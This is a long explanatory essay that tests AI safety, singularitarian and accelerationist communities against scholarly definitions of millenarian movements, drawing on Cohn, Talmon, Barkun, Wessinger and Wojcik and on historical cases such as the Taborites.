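# Are AI communities millenarian movements? The scholarly criteria and how AI safety, singularitarian and accelerationist groups measure against them

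## What is a millenarian movement, and which AI communities are compared with one?

A millenarian movement is a group of people who expect that a perfect order will soon replace the present one completely and bring salvation to the group as a whole. Historians and sociologists of religion have applied the term to medieval peasants, Pacific islanders and American Adventists. Critics and some scholars now also apply it to people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will transform human life or end it. Whether the term fits them depends on its criteria, which scholars dispute.

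### From a passage in Revelation to a type of movement

The word "millenarian" goes back to the twentieth chapter of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible. An angel binds Satan for a thousand years, and the martyrs come back to life and reign with Christ. Satan is then released, gathers the nations for a last battle and loses, and the dead rise to face judgment. The Latin *millennium* and the Greek *chilias*, which both mean a period of a thousand years, gave English the words "millennialism", "millenarianism" and the rarer "chiliasm". Most writers treat the three as synonyms.

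Christians have never agreed on how to read the passage. Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, recounts that several early theologians, including Justin Martyr and Irenaeus, took it as a forecast of an earthly kingdom centred on Jerusalem. Augustine, who wrote *City of God* after the sack of Rome in 410, took the thousand years to mean the present age of the church, which left believers no earthly kingdom to wait for. His view dominated much of medieval theology until the late twelfth century, when the abbot Joachim of Fiore again placed the age of peace within history, in the near future. Later groups took up arms for such hopes. In the 1520s, the followers of Thomas Müntzer joined the German peasants' revolt and tried to set up the Kingdom of God on earth.

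Anthropologists and historians described similar hopes among people with little or no connection to Christian doctrine. By the time the sociologist Yonina Talmon's *Millenarism* (1968) surveyed the field, "millenarian" had become the name for a general type of movement. Her examples include the Mahdist movements of Islam, the Ghost Dance of the North American Indians and the "cargo" cults of the South Pacific. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a British research centre on such movements, adds the White Lotus societies of China, which drew on Buddhist hopes for the coming Buddha Maitreya and helped to topple the Mongol dynasty. It also includes secular examples, such as strands of Marxism. Talmon and the historian Norman Cohn set strict criteria for what a millenarian movement must expect, and later scholars, above all Catherine Wessinger, relaxed them.

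This history left one word covering two different claims. One is that a modern movement's hopes descend from Revelation, through however many intermediaries. Svenungsson reserves the word for that line of influence. After the Second World War, Eric Voegelin, Karl Löwith and Cohn argued that communism and Nazism descended in this way from Joachim. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected that a parallel between a religious idea and a political one does not prove that the first produced the second. The other claim is only that a movement resembles the millenarian type, whatever its origins. Talmon used the word in this sense, so a group of programmers could match her type even if none of them had ever opened a Bible. Descent is a question for historians of ideas. The scholarly criteria test for resemblance, so a group that inherited a good deal from Christianity could still fail to meet them.

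### A belief, a believer and a movement

People also confuse three things that require different evidence: a millenarian belief, a person to whom that belief is central, and a millenarian movement. CenSAMM notes that writers use "millenarian" both for a belief and for the persons or groups to whom it is central. Joachim held the belief and devoted much of his writing to it, but he stayed loyal to the papacy and did not lead an uprising. Müntzer's followers were a movement because they recruited, had a leader, and acted together on what they expected.

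People who expect machines to surpass humans form a movement comparable with the historical ones only when they gather, raise money and act together. An engineer who expects this within ten years and changes her career because of it has made the belief central to her life, but she is not a movement on her own. Talmon found that the typical millenarian movement was short-lived and loosely organised, with a tight core of leaders and ardent believers and a large, ill-defined body of followers, so a community with no membership list can still qualify.

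### The vocabulary of the AI debate

These communities often use four terms to describe what they expect. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definition varies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its thinking, and proposes checking this with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. The second, superintelligence, is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

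Some people expect an "intelligence explosion" to lead from one to the other. The classic argument for it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

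Writers give the paper various dates, partly because Good worked on it for several years. The bibliographic database dblp, under *Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, lists it in 1965, while some catalogues have 1966. According to Good's own note, which the blog flyingpenguin reprints in *Good 1964*, he gave the talks behind the paper in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. He had already described the idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote of an "explosion" that might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it.

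People had thus considered both outcomes, and used religious language, before any of today's communities existed. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good predicted that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", but this was a joke, so it is poor evidence of what he believed.

The fourth term, the singularity, means a point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee the human future beyond it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word in a 1993 essay. An intelligence explosion is the most familiar route to a singularity, but some people use the word to mean only that technology in general speeds up greatly.

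### Three communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Much of it grew out of two groups: the rationalists, who gathered around the web forum LessWrong to practise better reasoning, and the effective altruists, who use similar reasoning to work out how to do the most good. One of the community's oldest organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it, and MIRI was the first organisation to work on it as a technical problem for superintelligence. MIRI now holds that AI companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, that the default result is human extinction, and that development should stop until someone solves it.

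Others ask for less, or attach more conditions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included the AI pioneer Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Few people would call Bannon a member of the AI safety community, so someone can share a movement's demand, and perhaps its fear, without belonging to it. Members of the community also disagree sharply with each other. Some work at Anthropic, which builds the systems in question, while others regard the company as part of the danger. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News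 Service of parties at which half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026).

Singularitarians expect a technological singularity and mostly welcome it. The word has had three meanings, which match the three things distinguished above. Mark Plus, who coined it in 1991, meant anyone who believes in the concept. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), meant someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. Yudkowsky wanted the word for a movement. In a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, he recalled asking Plus for ownership of it when he "decided to build a Singularitarian movement".

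The founding text of that movement is Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). It defines a singularitarian as someone who considers it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to bring that about. Merely thinking it likely does not count. Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison with religion and insisted that the singularity is a natural event which people cause by technical means. He denied that his principles were articles of faith, and asked anyone who equated the singularity with Armageddon to keep the two terms separate. But one principle, headed "Apotheosis", describes the possibility of endless growth and endless life for every human being, though he added that this future might prove unattainable. Critics and defenders can both quote the text accurately to support their case, which is one reason to assess each criterion separately.

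Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Their best-known group is "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. They count life as one such arrangement and intelligence as a faster one. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, since competition steers resources to whatever uses them best. In their view, regulation from above suppresses the variety this process needs, and people should instead help the process towards its limit, a "technocapital singularity". The *Notes* profess no particular loyalty to biological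 life and speak of following the "will of the universe". Not every accelerationist goes so far. Brennan reads the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent ally of this camp, as expecting AI to change the world about as much as the internet did.

### How the three overlap

The AI safety community and the singularitarians share a founder, and for years they shared an organisation. Yudkowsky published his *Principles* on 1 January 2000. On 27 July of that year, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI). Its goal, according to MIRI's own history, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had been sure that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely ethical, but he changed his mind, and around 2003 the institute turned to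 the alignment problem. It still co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit, and it changed its name to MIRI in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. MIRI now asks the world to stop developing smarter-than-human AI.

E/acc is a rival of effective altruism. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, Beff explains that effective altruism was popular and that he and his friends picked the name e/acc to "troll" it. The safety side has also influenced AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

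Commentators disagree about how alike these communities are. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who is now a critic, told Religion News Service that safety advocates and accelerationists belong to one family, since both want humanity to remake itself and settle space and differ mainly over timing. Brennan concedes some likeness, comparing it to the special dislike Lutherans have for a different kind of Lutheran, but thinks it dishonest to group Andreessen with people who expect AI either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Brennan has the stronger case on this point. The communities' shared history explains why they use the same words, but it doesn't show that they expect the same thing, and some of them plainly disagree about how large the coming change will be.

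### The comparison in public debate

The comparison with religion has spread beyond academia. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The man prosecutors charged had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky as an influence; his parents and lawyer point to a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. On the day it happened, Andreessen wrote of an "apocalypse cult" whose preachers share responsibility for what their followers do. Torres describes Andreessen's side and Yudkowsky's together as a "secular religion". The philosopher Seth Lazar calls Torres's account highly polemical and says it leaves out many strands in the history of AI.

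These accusations come from a heated dispute, and their wording is loose. Calling a group an "apocalypse cult" accuses it of apocalypticism, the expectation that the present world will soon end or be overturned. A millenarian movement must also expect a better world to follow. CenSAMM observes that liberal politicians and writers have long used millenarian terms to discredit rivals on the left and the right as fanatics.

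A fairer test applies each scholarly criterion to each of the three communities and gives one of three verdicts. A community "meets" a criterion if its founding texts or leading organisations express the view or show the behaviour in question, and its members broadly go along with it. It "partly meets" the criterion if only one wing does so, or if the community holds a weaker version. It "fails" if the trait is missing or the community rejects it. The verdicts apply to communities, not individuals, because some people belong to more than one community and some have changed their minds. Yudkowsky's writing from 2000, for example, is treated as evidence about singularitarians, and his current arguments as evidence about AI safety.

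## What did Cohn, Talmon and Barkun require of a millenarian movement?

Most scholars of millenarian movements adopt or amend the definition of Norman Cohn, a British historian. Cohn interrogated members of the SS in Vienna after the Second World War, and he also read the work of many Nazi ideologues. According to CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, this convinced him that ideological fanaticism had made many of the century's worst crimes possible. He then looked for medieval forerunners of that fanaticism. *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) follows heretical and revolutionary groups across northern and central Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. The groups that shaped his definition were mostly poor Christians in times of upheaval, gathered around a prophet and sometimes armed.

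### Cohn's five features

Cohn called a religious movement millenarian if it was inspired by the "phantasy" of a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, quotes these five features from the 1970 edition of his book.

"Collective" means that the faithful enjoy salvation as a group, though that group may leave out most of humanity. Someone who hopes only that her own soul will reach heaven does not expect collective salvation.

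"Terrestrial" means salvation happens on earth rather than in heaven. The biblical book of Daniel is a borderline case. Cohn called its seventh chapter a millenarian manifesto, but CDAMM's *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism* points out that the book never describes an earthly Jewish kingdom in detail. Daniel closes with the wise shining like stars in the company of angels.

Cohn used "imminent" to mean that the change would come both soon and suddenly, so a slow improvement that has already begun doesn't qualify, because it isn't sudden. The Jewish apocalypse known as 4 Ezra, from about the end of the first century CE, doesn't qualify because the change it describes is too distant. It promises that a messiah will reign on earth for four hundred years, but it also divides history into twelve parts and places Ezra, its supposed author, who lived centuries earlier, in the tenth. The biblical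 scholar Philip Esler, whom CDAMM cites, calculated that the present age would last some 1,315 years after Ezra's death. The book's first readers therefore still had centuries to wait, and it counselled them to be patient.

The criterion "total" is the hardest to meet. It requires life on earth to change so completely that the new order is "no mere improvement on the present but perfection itself". By this standard, curing every known disease would be only a vast improvement if people still quarrelled, aged and died.

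"Miraculous" means that supernatural agencies bring about the change or help to do so. Human effort can also play a part, so believers who fight for the kingdom can still qualify. In a 1962 essay, Cohn wrote of agencies "consciously regarded as supernatural", so the test is what the believers themselves think. A group that attributes the coming change to engineering therefore does not meet this criterion, even if an outsider finds its hopes magical. Catherine Wessinger later replaced "supernatural" with "superhuman" and broadened the definition to include salvation in heaven.

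Two words in the definition but outside the list also matter. "Phantasy" implies that the hope is unfounded. Anyone who wants to use the features as a test can drop the word, because none of them depends on it. "Religious" is harder to drop, because it could exclude a secular group before anyone had looked at what the group expects. Cohn himself compared religious and secular ideas. In tracing modern totalitarianism back to medieval prophecy, he compared Lenin's ideas with those of a Bohemian preacher of the 1420s.

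### Talmon's formula

In *Millenarism*, Yonina Talmon applied the term to religious movements that expect "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation". Four of these adjectives match Cohn's. She added "ultimate", meaning that the redemption is final and irrevocable because time runs towards a last state and stops there. This differs from "total", which describes how much changes.

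The thousand-year kingdom in Revelation ends when Satan is released and goes to war again. CDAMM notes that neither this reign nor the four-hundred-year reign in 4 Ezra is the final end, which comes only with a new creation. Revelation's millennium, taken by itself, would therefore fail the criterion that salvation be final.

Talmon was less strict than Cohn about timing. She wrote that believers live in tense expectation of a millennium close at hand, but she did not add, as Cohn did, that it would come suddenly. Some movements in her survey expected the end any day or set a date, while others thought it near but not immediate. Gradual progress would still not meet her criteria, because she also described the millenarian view of salvation as revolutionary and catastrophic.

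The other difference is that Talmon's formula omits "miraculous". She still thought every millenarian movement believes in divine action, though she didn't make it one of her five terms. Later in the article she writes that all such movements are vague about how the new order will arrive, expect divine intervention to produce it somehow, and take history to follow a predetermined plan. The difference between the definitions hardly matters for the historical cases, but it does for a movement with no god. Cohn's definition clearly excludes such a movement, whereas Talmon's five adjectives could all apply to it, and only the word "religious" would count against calling it millenarian.

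Talmon observed that secular revolutionary movements have a "semireligious character", in that they claim to explain the whole of history and demand unquestioning faith. She also thought that similar conditions give rise to both these and millenarian movements. But she treated the secular movements as relatives of millenarism rather than examples of it.

### What is typical but not required

Besides the definition, *Millenarism* describes many traits that most of these movements share, though Talmon recorded exceptions to nearly every trait. Critics who call a group millenarian often have these traits in mind, perhaps because a charismatic leader or a frenzied crowd is easier to spot than a doctrine of total salvation.

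| Trait | Usual form | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Messiah | A redeemer mediates between the human and the divine | God sometimes redeems people directly |
| Leadership | A charismatic leader whom followers believe to have supernatural power | Several leaders may divide the work, for example a prophet and an organiser |
| Elect and outsiders | Followers see history as a struggle between saints and devils | Some groups save only their own people or race, others anyone who repents |
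| Behaviour | Wild ritual, trances, deliberate breaking of taboos | A minority practise strict self-discipline, as the Black Muslims did |
| Attitude to the past | Most movements want something new | Some want to revive an older way of life |
| Role of the followers | Often militant | Some wait passively for God to act |
| Catastrophe and redemption | A time of disaster comes before the perfect age | In some cases one appears without the other |

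Talmon listed the division between the elect and outsiders among the features that vary, but she wrote that there are "always God's people within and the ungodly without". Movements differ in how they draw the line and whether they mainly try to keep people out or bring them in. She derived the division from the idea that salvation is collective, which makes it very nearly a defining feature. A movement that expected all of humanity to be saved, whatever anyone believed or did, would be an odd case for her.

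Millenarian doctrine can make followers passive or militant, so an observer can't identify a millenarian group by either trait. If salvation is certain and comes from above, believers have nothing to do except wait. But people who are sure they are on the winning side may also act with unusual energy. Talmon found groups that stopped work, refused military service or migrated, and others that armed themselves and attacked the authorities. Persecution could turn a passive group into a violent one.

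Talmon's remark about catastrophe and redemption is harder to reconcile with her definition. She said that most movements expect both, but that in a number of cases one appears without the other. A movement that expects redemption without catastrophe still fits the definition, but one that expects only catastrophe does not, because all five adjectives describe "salvation". Talmon did not explain how such a group could qualify. It is safer to keep to her definition and call the expectation of catastrophe alone apocalypticism. Otherwise anyone who predicted a great disaster, on whatever grounds, would partly count as millenarian.

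### A full fit: the Taborites of 1420

The Taborites, whom Talmon calls the extreme wing of the Hussites, meet all of these criteria. The Hussites took their name from Jan Hus, a Czech preacher burned at the stake for heresy in 1415. In 1419 the more radical Hussites began to gather on hilltops in southern Bohemia and named one of the hills Tabor, after the mountain in the Bible. Their priests announced that God would destroy the sinful world in mid-February 1420, and that only those who fled to five chosen towns would escape. Many peasants sold what they had and went.

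When February passed and the world had not ended, the preachers taught that Christ had already returned in secret, and that the faithful must purge the earth of sinners before he showed himself openly. That spring the brethren occupied the site of an abandoned fortress, named it Tábor and put their money into common chests.

The Taborites' salvation was collective, since it belonged only to those who had joined the brethren. It was terrestrial, because Christ would come down and hold a great feast on the mountains, and the saints would reign in this world. It was imminent in both of Cohn's senses, as the preachers gave a date only weeks away and compared the destruction to that of Sodom. It was total, since kings, lords, taxes and private property would disappear, and women would give birth without pain. It was miraculous, because although the Taborites did a good deal of the killing themselves,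 they believed they were acting as instruments of Christ. It was also "ultimate" in Talmon's sense, because they taught that no sin would remain in the kingdom, which left nothing that could bring the old order back.

Some of the more extravagant claims about them come from lists of errors that their opponents in Prague drew up, and a hostile scribe may have exaggerated what he heard. The evidence for the February prophecy and the common chests is stronger.

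The Taborites show most of Talmon's typical traits too. Their messiah was Christ. They had no single leader, but divided the work as she describes, between prophets, such as the priest Martin Húska, and a military organiser, Jan Žižka. Within a few months they went from flight to war, partly because a prophecy failed and partly because the pope proclaimed a crusade against the Hussites in March. By the autumn they were collecting dues from the peasants around Tábor, much as the old lords had done. Talmon describes this outcome as common. When the appointed day passes, she says, some movements break up, and others postpone the kingdom and settle down as institutions.

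### Madness or politics?

Cohn thought that the crowds around the medieval prophets and those that followed Hitler and Lenin shared the symptoms of a "paranoiac delusion". CDAMM lists these symptoms as the belief that one's own class or race is destined to triumph, the attribution of enormous power to the enemy, a refusal to accept that human nature has limits, and an obsession with prophecies that cannot fail. In Cohn's account, rapid urban growth, insecure work and the collapse of older social ties left people disoriented, and a famine or a call to crusade could then trigger the delusion.

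The best-known opponent of this view was the anthropologist Peter Worsley, whose *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957) dealt with the cargo cults of Melanesia. *Millenarism* sets out his school's argument that people who want to overthrow an entire social order must first break rules they have absorbed since childhood, which takes great effort and produces deep guilt. On this account, that effort and guilt cause much of the hysteria, and followers often break taboos deliberately to found a new brotherhood with a new morality. Their apparent paranoia reflects the contradictions of their situation rather than their state of mind. The school also holds that millenarism is politically useful because it brings hostile groups together, produces new leaders and prepares people with no political experience for organised action.

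Talmon sided with neither view. She suspected that scholars who favoured gradual reform saw the movements as madness, while those who favoured revolution saw them as its forerunners. She also noticed that the two sides had studied different movements. The favourable view came mainly from research on rising groups, whose millenarian phase led into national or socialist politics. The unfavourable view was based on groups that were declining or had no chance of success, including most of the medieval ones, whose outbursts changed little. If she was right, each side described its own cases fairly well but was wrong to generalise from them.

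Later historians have been harder on Cohn than on Worsley. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, Cohn presented the German flagellants of 1349, who whipped themselves in procession during the Black Death, as bloodthirsty seekers of the millennium. Lerner (1981), in *The Black Death and Western European Eschatological Mentalities*, found that only two sources connect them with millenarian ideas. One is a fifteenth-century manuscript that ascribes to them a song predicting that the religious orders would die out within seventeen years and a new order would replace them. Cohn was certain that the flagellants meant themselves, but the text doesn't say so, and it goes on to predict that the old orders will return in glory. The other source is a letter, supposedly delivered by an angel, which promises good times if people repent. That passage was already about 150 years old, so it did not originate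 with the flagellants.

Lerner still thought it likely that the flagellants were millenarians, but he considered this ordinary. He judged that most people who reflected on the meaning of the plague expected a better age on earth before the Last Judgement, and that they used the idea to endure their troubles more often than to start a revolution. The flagellants marched mainly to do penance and turn away God's anger. Sweet's review of new work in the field, *Millennialism in America* (1979), reports the same change of mind among historians of England and America. They had found millennial beliefs in the writings of James I, Oliver Cromwell and Thomas Hobbes, which makes it difficult to dismiss such beliefs as the delusions of desperate outcasts. These historians had begun to treat them as natural and often rational.

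Baghos (2023), in *Nuancing the 'Millennium' in the Writings of Norman Cohn*, makes a narrower complaint about Cohn's vocabulary. He accepts Cohn's approach to medieval and modern movements but objects that Cohn grouped apocalypticism, eschatology (doctrines about the last things) and chiliasm under one heading. Baghos argues that Cohn therefore misdescribed the earliest Christians, who believed they already experienced God's kingdom in the church and were waiting only for its completion.

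According to CDAMM, after Cohn retired in 1980 he came to think that the psychoanalytic approach could not explain social phenomena. His five features do not depend on that approach. They describe what a movement expects, so Worsley's Melanesians could meet them while being sane. Lerner criticizes Cohn's evidence but still names Cohn's definition among those he follows. He requires only "radical betterment", whereas Cohn required perfection.

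### Barkun: is disaster a criterion or a cause?

The definition in political scientist Michael Barkun's *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974) added little to earlier ones. Lerner cites it with Cohn's and Talmon's to support the usual view that millenarians expect an imminent and radical change for the better on earth. Barkun did stress action more than Talmon had. Lerner quotes him on "an active desire to speed the inevitable result", often by violence, and considers this emphasis typical of scholars influenced by Cohn, who were mostly looking for revolutionaries.

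Barkun added an explanation of why millenarian movements arise. He argued that they follow from disasters, especially repeated ones, that destroy the world people know and leave them open to ideas they would otherwise reject. According to the publisher's summary, *Disaster and the Millennium* moves from the characteristics of disasters to their psychological effects, then to conversion and whether such movements are rational. Sweet read Barkun as saying that disasters cause temporary insanity, which produces millenarian movements. He called the thesis tautological because Barkun distinguished these movements from others by the presence of "real" disasters.

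Sweet's objection depends on whether disaster is part of the definition of a millenarian movement or part of the explanation for it. If a movement counts as millenarian only when it follows a disaster, Barkun's claim that disasters precede such movements is true by definition. If the definition refers only to what people expect, his claim can be checked and might be false. It is therefore best to treat disaster as a proposed cause, not a criterion. Barkun also means disasters that have already happened to the believers. A catastrophe that a group predicts is part of its doctrine and is not evidence for or against his claim.

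As a causal claim, his thesis has mixed support. The Black Death fits it, if Lerner is right about how people interpreted the plague. The Sabbatean movement of the seventeenth century, whose followers believed that the Jewish mystic Sabbatai Zevi was the Messiah, fits badly. It broke out shortly after two waves of massacres had killed many thousands of Jews in Poland. *Millenarism* points out that the movement was just as powerful, and sometimes more so, in countries where Jews lived in comparative peace as in the communities that had suffered most, although historians long assumed that the massacres had caused it. It also attracted rich merchants as well as beggars. Talmon gave more weight to the mystical teachings of Isaac Luria, which had spread throughout the Jewish world and led people to expect redemption soon. People therefore seem to need a millenarian idea before disaster can strengthen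 their hope in it.

### Barkun on secular doom

Nine years later, in his essay "Divided Apocalypse" (1983), Barkun compared secular writers who predicted the end of the world with the Protestant preachers of the time. Pielke reprints long extracts from the essay in *The New Apocalypticism*. Barkun observed that the secular writers were often academics, and that they addressed officials, business leaders and journalists who might have the power to prevent a planetary catastrophe. Their forecasts often came from computer models, but he thought they inspired the same awe as talk of the end times always had. *The End of the World As We Know It* reports that he traced the secular literature to two works of the early 1970s, the biologist Barry Commoner's *The Closing Circle* and a publication of the Club of Rome.

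Barkun contrasted fundamentalist and secular views of the end mainly by how they explain its causes. A fundamentalist preacher takes a war or an earthquake as a sign of an end that God has already fixed, whereas a secular writer takes present events as causes of the end. People produce many of those causes and can avert the end by choosing differently, so in the secular view the outcome is uncertain. Barkun thought this made the secular view more hopeful in principle, but only up to a point, because no amount of vigilance can rule out malice, ignorance or accident.

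Barkun also found a moral difficulty in secular accounts of catastrophe. In the biblical story the wicked perish and the good survive, but a poisoned planet kills everyone alike. According to Barkun, some secular writers restored a degree of moral order by blaming small, powerful groups that control economic or military resources, which creates a contest between good and evil much like Armageddon. Others blamed the victims in part, because they might have prevented the disaster by acting more wisely.

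Pielke, who writes about climate policy, applies these passages from Barkun to climate activists and, in his article's subtitle, calls their warnings "secular, millenarian prophesy". The application is his own, and the word "millenarian" goes further than the passages he quotes. In them, Barkun called the secular writers apocalyptic but reserved the phrase "New Apocalypticism" for the religious side, which he considered rooted in Protestant millenarianism. The secular writers fall well short of Cohn's criteria. They expected no miracle, and if everyone heeded them, the result would be a smaller risk of disaster, which is far from perfection.

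## How did later scholars widen the definition, and what does the wider one let in?

Cohn drew his five features from medieval Christians who expected God to remake the earth. Scholars of twentieth-century new religions found groups that behaved in much the same way but put their hopes in a spaceship, another planet or hidden masters in the Himalayas. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions at Loyola University New Orleans, widened the definition of "millenarian" to include such groups, and most later scholars start from her definition or argue against it.

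### How Wessinger changed Cohn's definition

In her encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements*, Wessinger quotes Cohn's list and then alters it to fit particular groups, starting with where salvation takes place. Members of the Solar Temple first expected a New Age on earth. When they lost that hope, they decided to make a "transit" to salvation on another planet, and the group carried out murders and suicides in Switzerland, Quebec and France between 1994 and 1997. By Cohn's criteria, the Solar Temple would have stopped being millenarian when it stopped expecting salvation on earth, which is also when it became most dangerous. Wessinger thinks believers easily make this shift once events have disproved their earthly hopes.

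Wessinger allowed salvation to be heavenly as well as earthly because Heaven's Gate expected it soon and as a group, but not on earth. Its members, who killed themselves together near San Diego in 1997, thought the planet was a garden about to be "spaded under" with everyone in it. They planned to leave their bodies, which they called vehicles, and board a "mother ship", where they would receive eternal, sexless extraterrestrial bodies and go on to guide evolution on other planets. The spaceship doesn't fit neatly into the category of heaven, since believers thought of it as a physical object in the same universe, but it clearly fails Cohn's test that salvation happen on this earth.

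Wessinger's other change was to replace Cohn's "supernatural" agency with a "superhuman" one, a term that covers both gods and aliens. Many UFO groups do not meet Cohn's requirement, because they expect extraterrestrials to do what God, angels and devils do in older religions but think the change will follow natural laws. She groups these beings together because they resemble each other in more than power. People normally can't see them, and believers say that they contact only certain individuals. Under her definition, believers can expect salvation to follow natural laws, but a superhuman being must still bring it about.

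The resulting definition is belief in "an imminent transition to a collective salvation", on earth or in heaven, accomplished by superhuman agencies. Wessinger adds that this salvation removes the unpleasant limitations of the human condition. This is close to Cohn's criterion that salvation be "total", but in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024), Wessinger says that a collective salvation may not be completely total. Someone who expects sickness and poverty to end, but not every human failing, could therefore qualify.

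The same essay repeats the wording of her introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Millennialism* (2011). This wording adds to the encyclopedia article's version that the faithful will experience well-being, and that the superhuman agent works either alone or with people who follow a "divine or superhuman will and plan". All three versions therefore include a superhuman agent. The later wording is stricter in one respect, because a law of history or nature might count as a power greater than human but has no will or plan.

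### Catastrophic and progressive millennialism

Wessinger's two main types come from her doctoral research on Annie Besant (1847–1933), a British atheist and socialist who later led the Theosophical Society. Scholars at the time used two Christian terms. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years and set up the kingdom himself. Postmillennialists expect people to build the kingdom and Christ to return after the thousand years. Scholars also assumed that only premillennial movements had a messiah. Besant did not fit these categories because she believed in progress, as postmillennialists did, but from 1908 she also lectured on the coming of a World Teacher, who was to speak through a young Indian, Jiddu Krishnamurti.

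Wessinger wanted terms that did not depend on the date of Christ's return, and she chose "catastrophic" and "progressive" millennialism. Catastrophic millennialism is the belief that superhuman agencies will soon destroy the present order violently and bring a collective salvation. Its believers consider people too corrupt for gradual reform. Progressive millennialism is the belief that people will bring about the salvation themselves, in harmony with a divine or superhuman plan. Wessinger's examples include the Social Gospel movement, whose Protestant members tried to build God's kingdom through social reform. "Progressive" refers to a belief in progress, not to left-wing politics, and Wessinger also applies the term to the New Apostolic Reformation, an American Pentecostal movement whose members are very conservative.

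A group can move from one type to the other. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, at first expected a New Age to arrive through progress. Its expectations became more catastrophic as anti-cult campaigners attacked it and it turned towards Eastern Orthodox Christianity. According to *New Religious Movements*, a group may also move the other way, playing down its prophecies of doom as its members come to feel at home in society.

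Wessinger first assumed that progressive movements would be peaceful. In 2000 she edited a book of case studies that included three movements that believed fervently in progress and killed millions. Robert Ellwood wrote about the Nazis, Richard Salter about the Khmer Rouge, and Scott Lowe about Mao's Great Leap Forward, during which some thirty million people starved. Ellwood argued that such movements use revolution to speed up progress to an apocalyptic rate. Wessinger now accepts that the distinction between her two types tends to break down in revolutionary movements, because both divide the world into good and evil and look for hidden enemies.

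Wessinger also concludes that progressive millennialism need not be imminent. The Rectified Confucian Way, a Korean movement that Uri Kaplan studied, teaches that the Confucian millennium began in 1988 and will be completed little by little, as members send children to etiquette camps and perform family rites. Wessinger accepts the movement as progressive millennialism, but her definition, which she reprints in the same essay, still requires an imminent transition. Taken literally, it excludes the Korean group, as Cohn's would.

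Deleting "imminent" would resolve this but make the definition too broad. Most Christian churches teach that God will one day raise the dead and gather the faithful, and nearly all of them would then qualify. It seems better to keep the requirement and treat the Korean movement as an exception, or as a borderline case like those that Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions, calls "managed millennialism". In those groups, salvation is near enough for each member's efforts to count, but too far off to disrupt anyone's job or family life.

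### Disasters that people can avert

Catastrophic millennialists usually think the disaster is certain. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, describes people who think catastrophe is just as near but believe the right action will prevent or postpone it. In his main definition, that action is spiritual or ritual. For more than twenty years, Veronica Lueken, a Catholic in Queens, New York, reported warnings from the Virgin Mary that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would kill three-quarters of humanity unless people repented, prayed the rosary and returned to traditional Catholicism. The date depended on how much human sin angered God.

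Wojcik contrasts Lueken's followers with dispensationalists, evangelical Christians who, like the fundamentalist preachers Barkun described, believe the end is fixed. Some dispensationalists consider it heretical to seek peace in the Middle East, because doing so denies God's plan.

In *New Religious Movements*, Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism a distinctive form of catastrophic millennialism. Wojcik separates the two because avertive believers do not think the destruction is wholly predetermined or the world is past saving. His classification is more consistent, even with Wessinger's own definition of millennialism. A group that hopes only to keep the world from ending does not expect a collective salvation, so it cannot be millennialist.

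Wojcik has a separate term, "avertive millennialism", for groups that believe the action that prevents the disaster also helps to bring about salvation. Wessinger finds this belief in Nazism. Drawing on the historian David Redles, she writes that the Nazis believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first, and that salvation for the German people would follow the killing.

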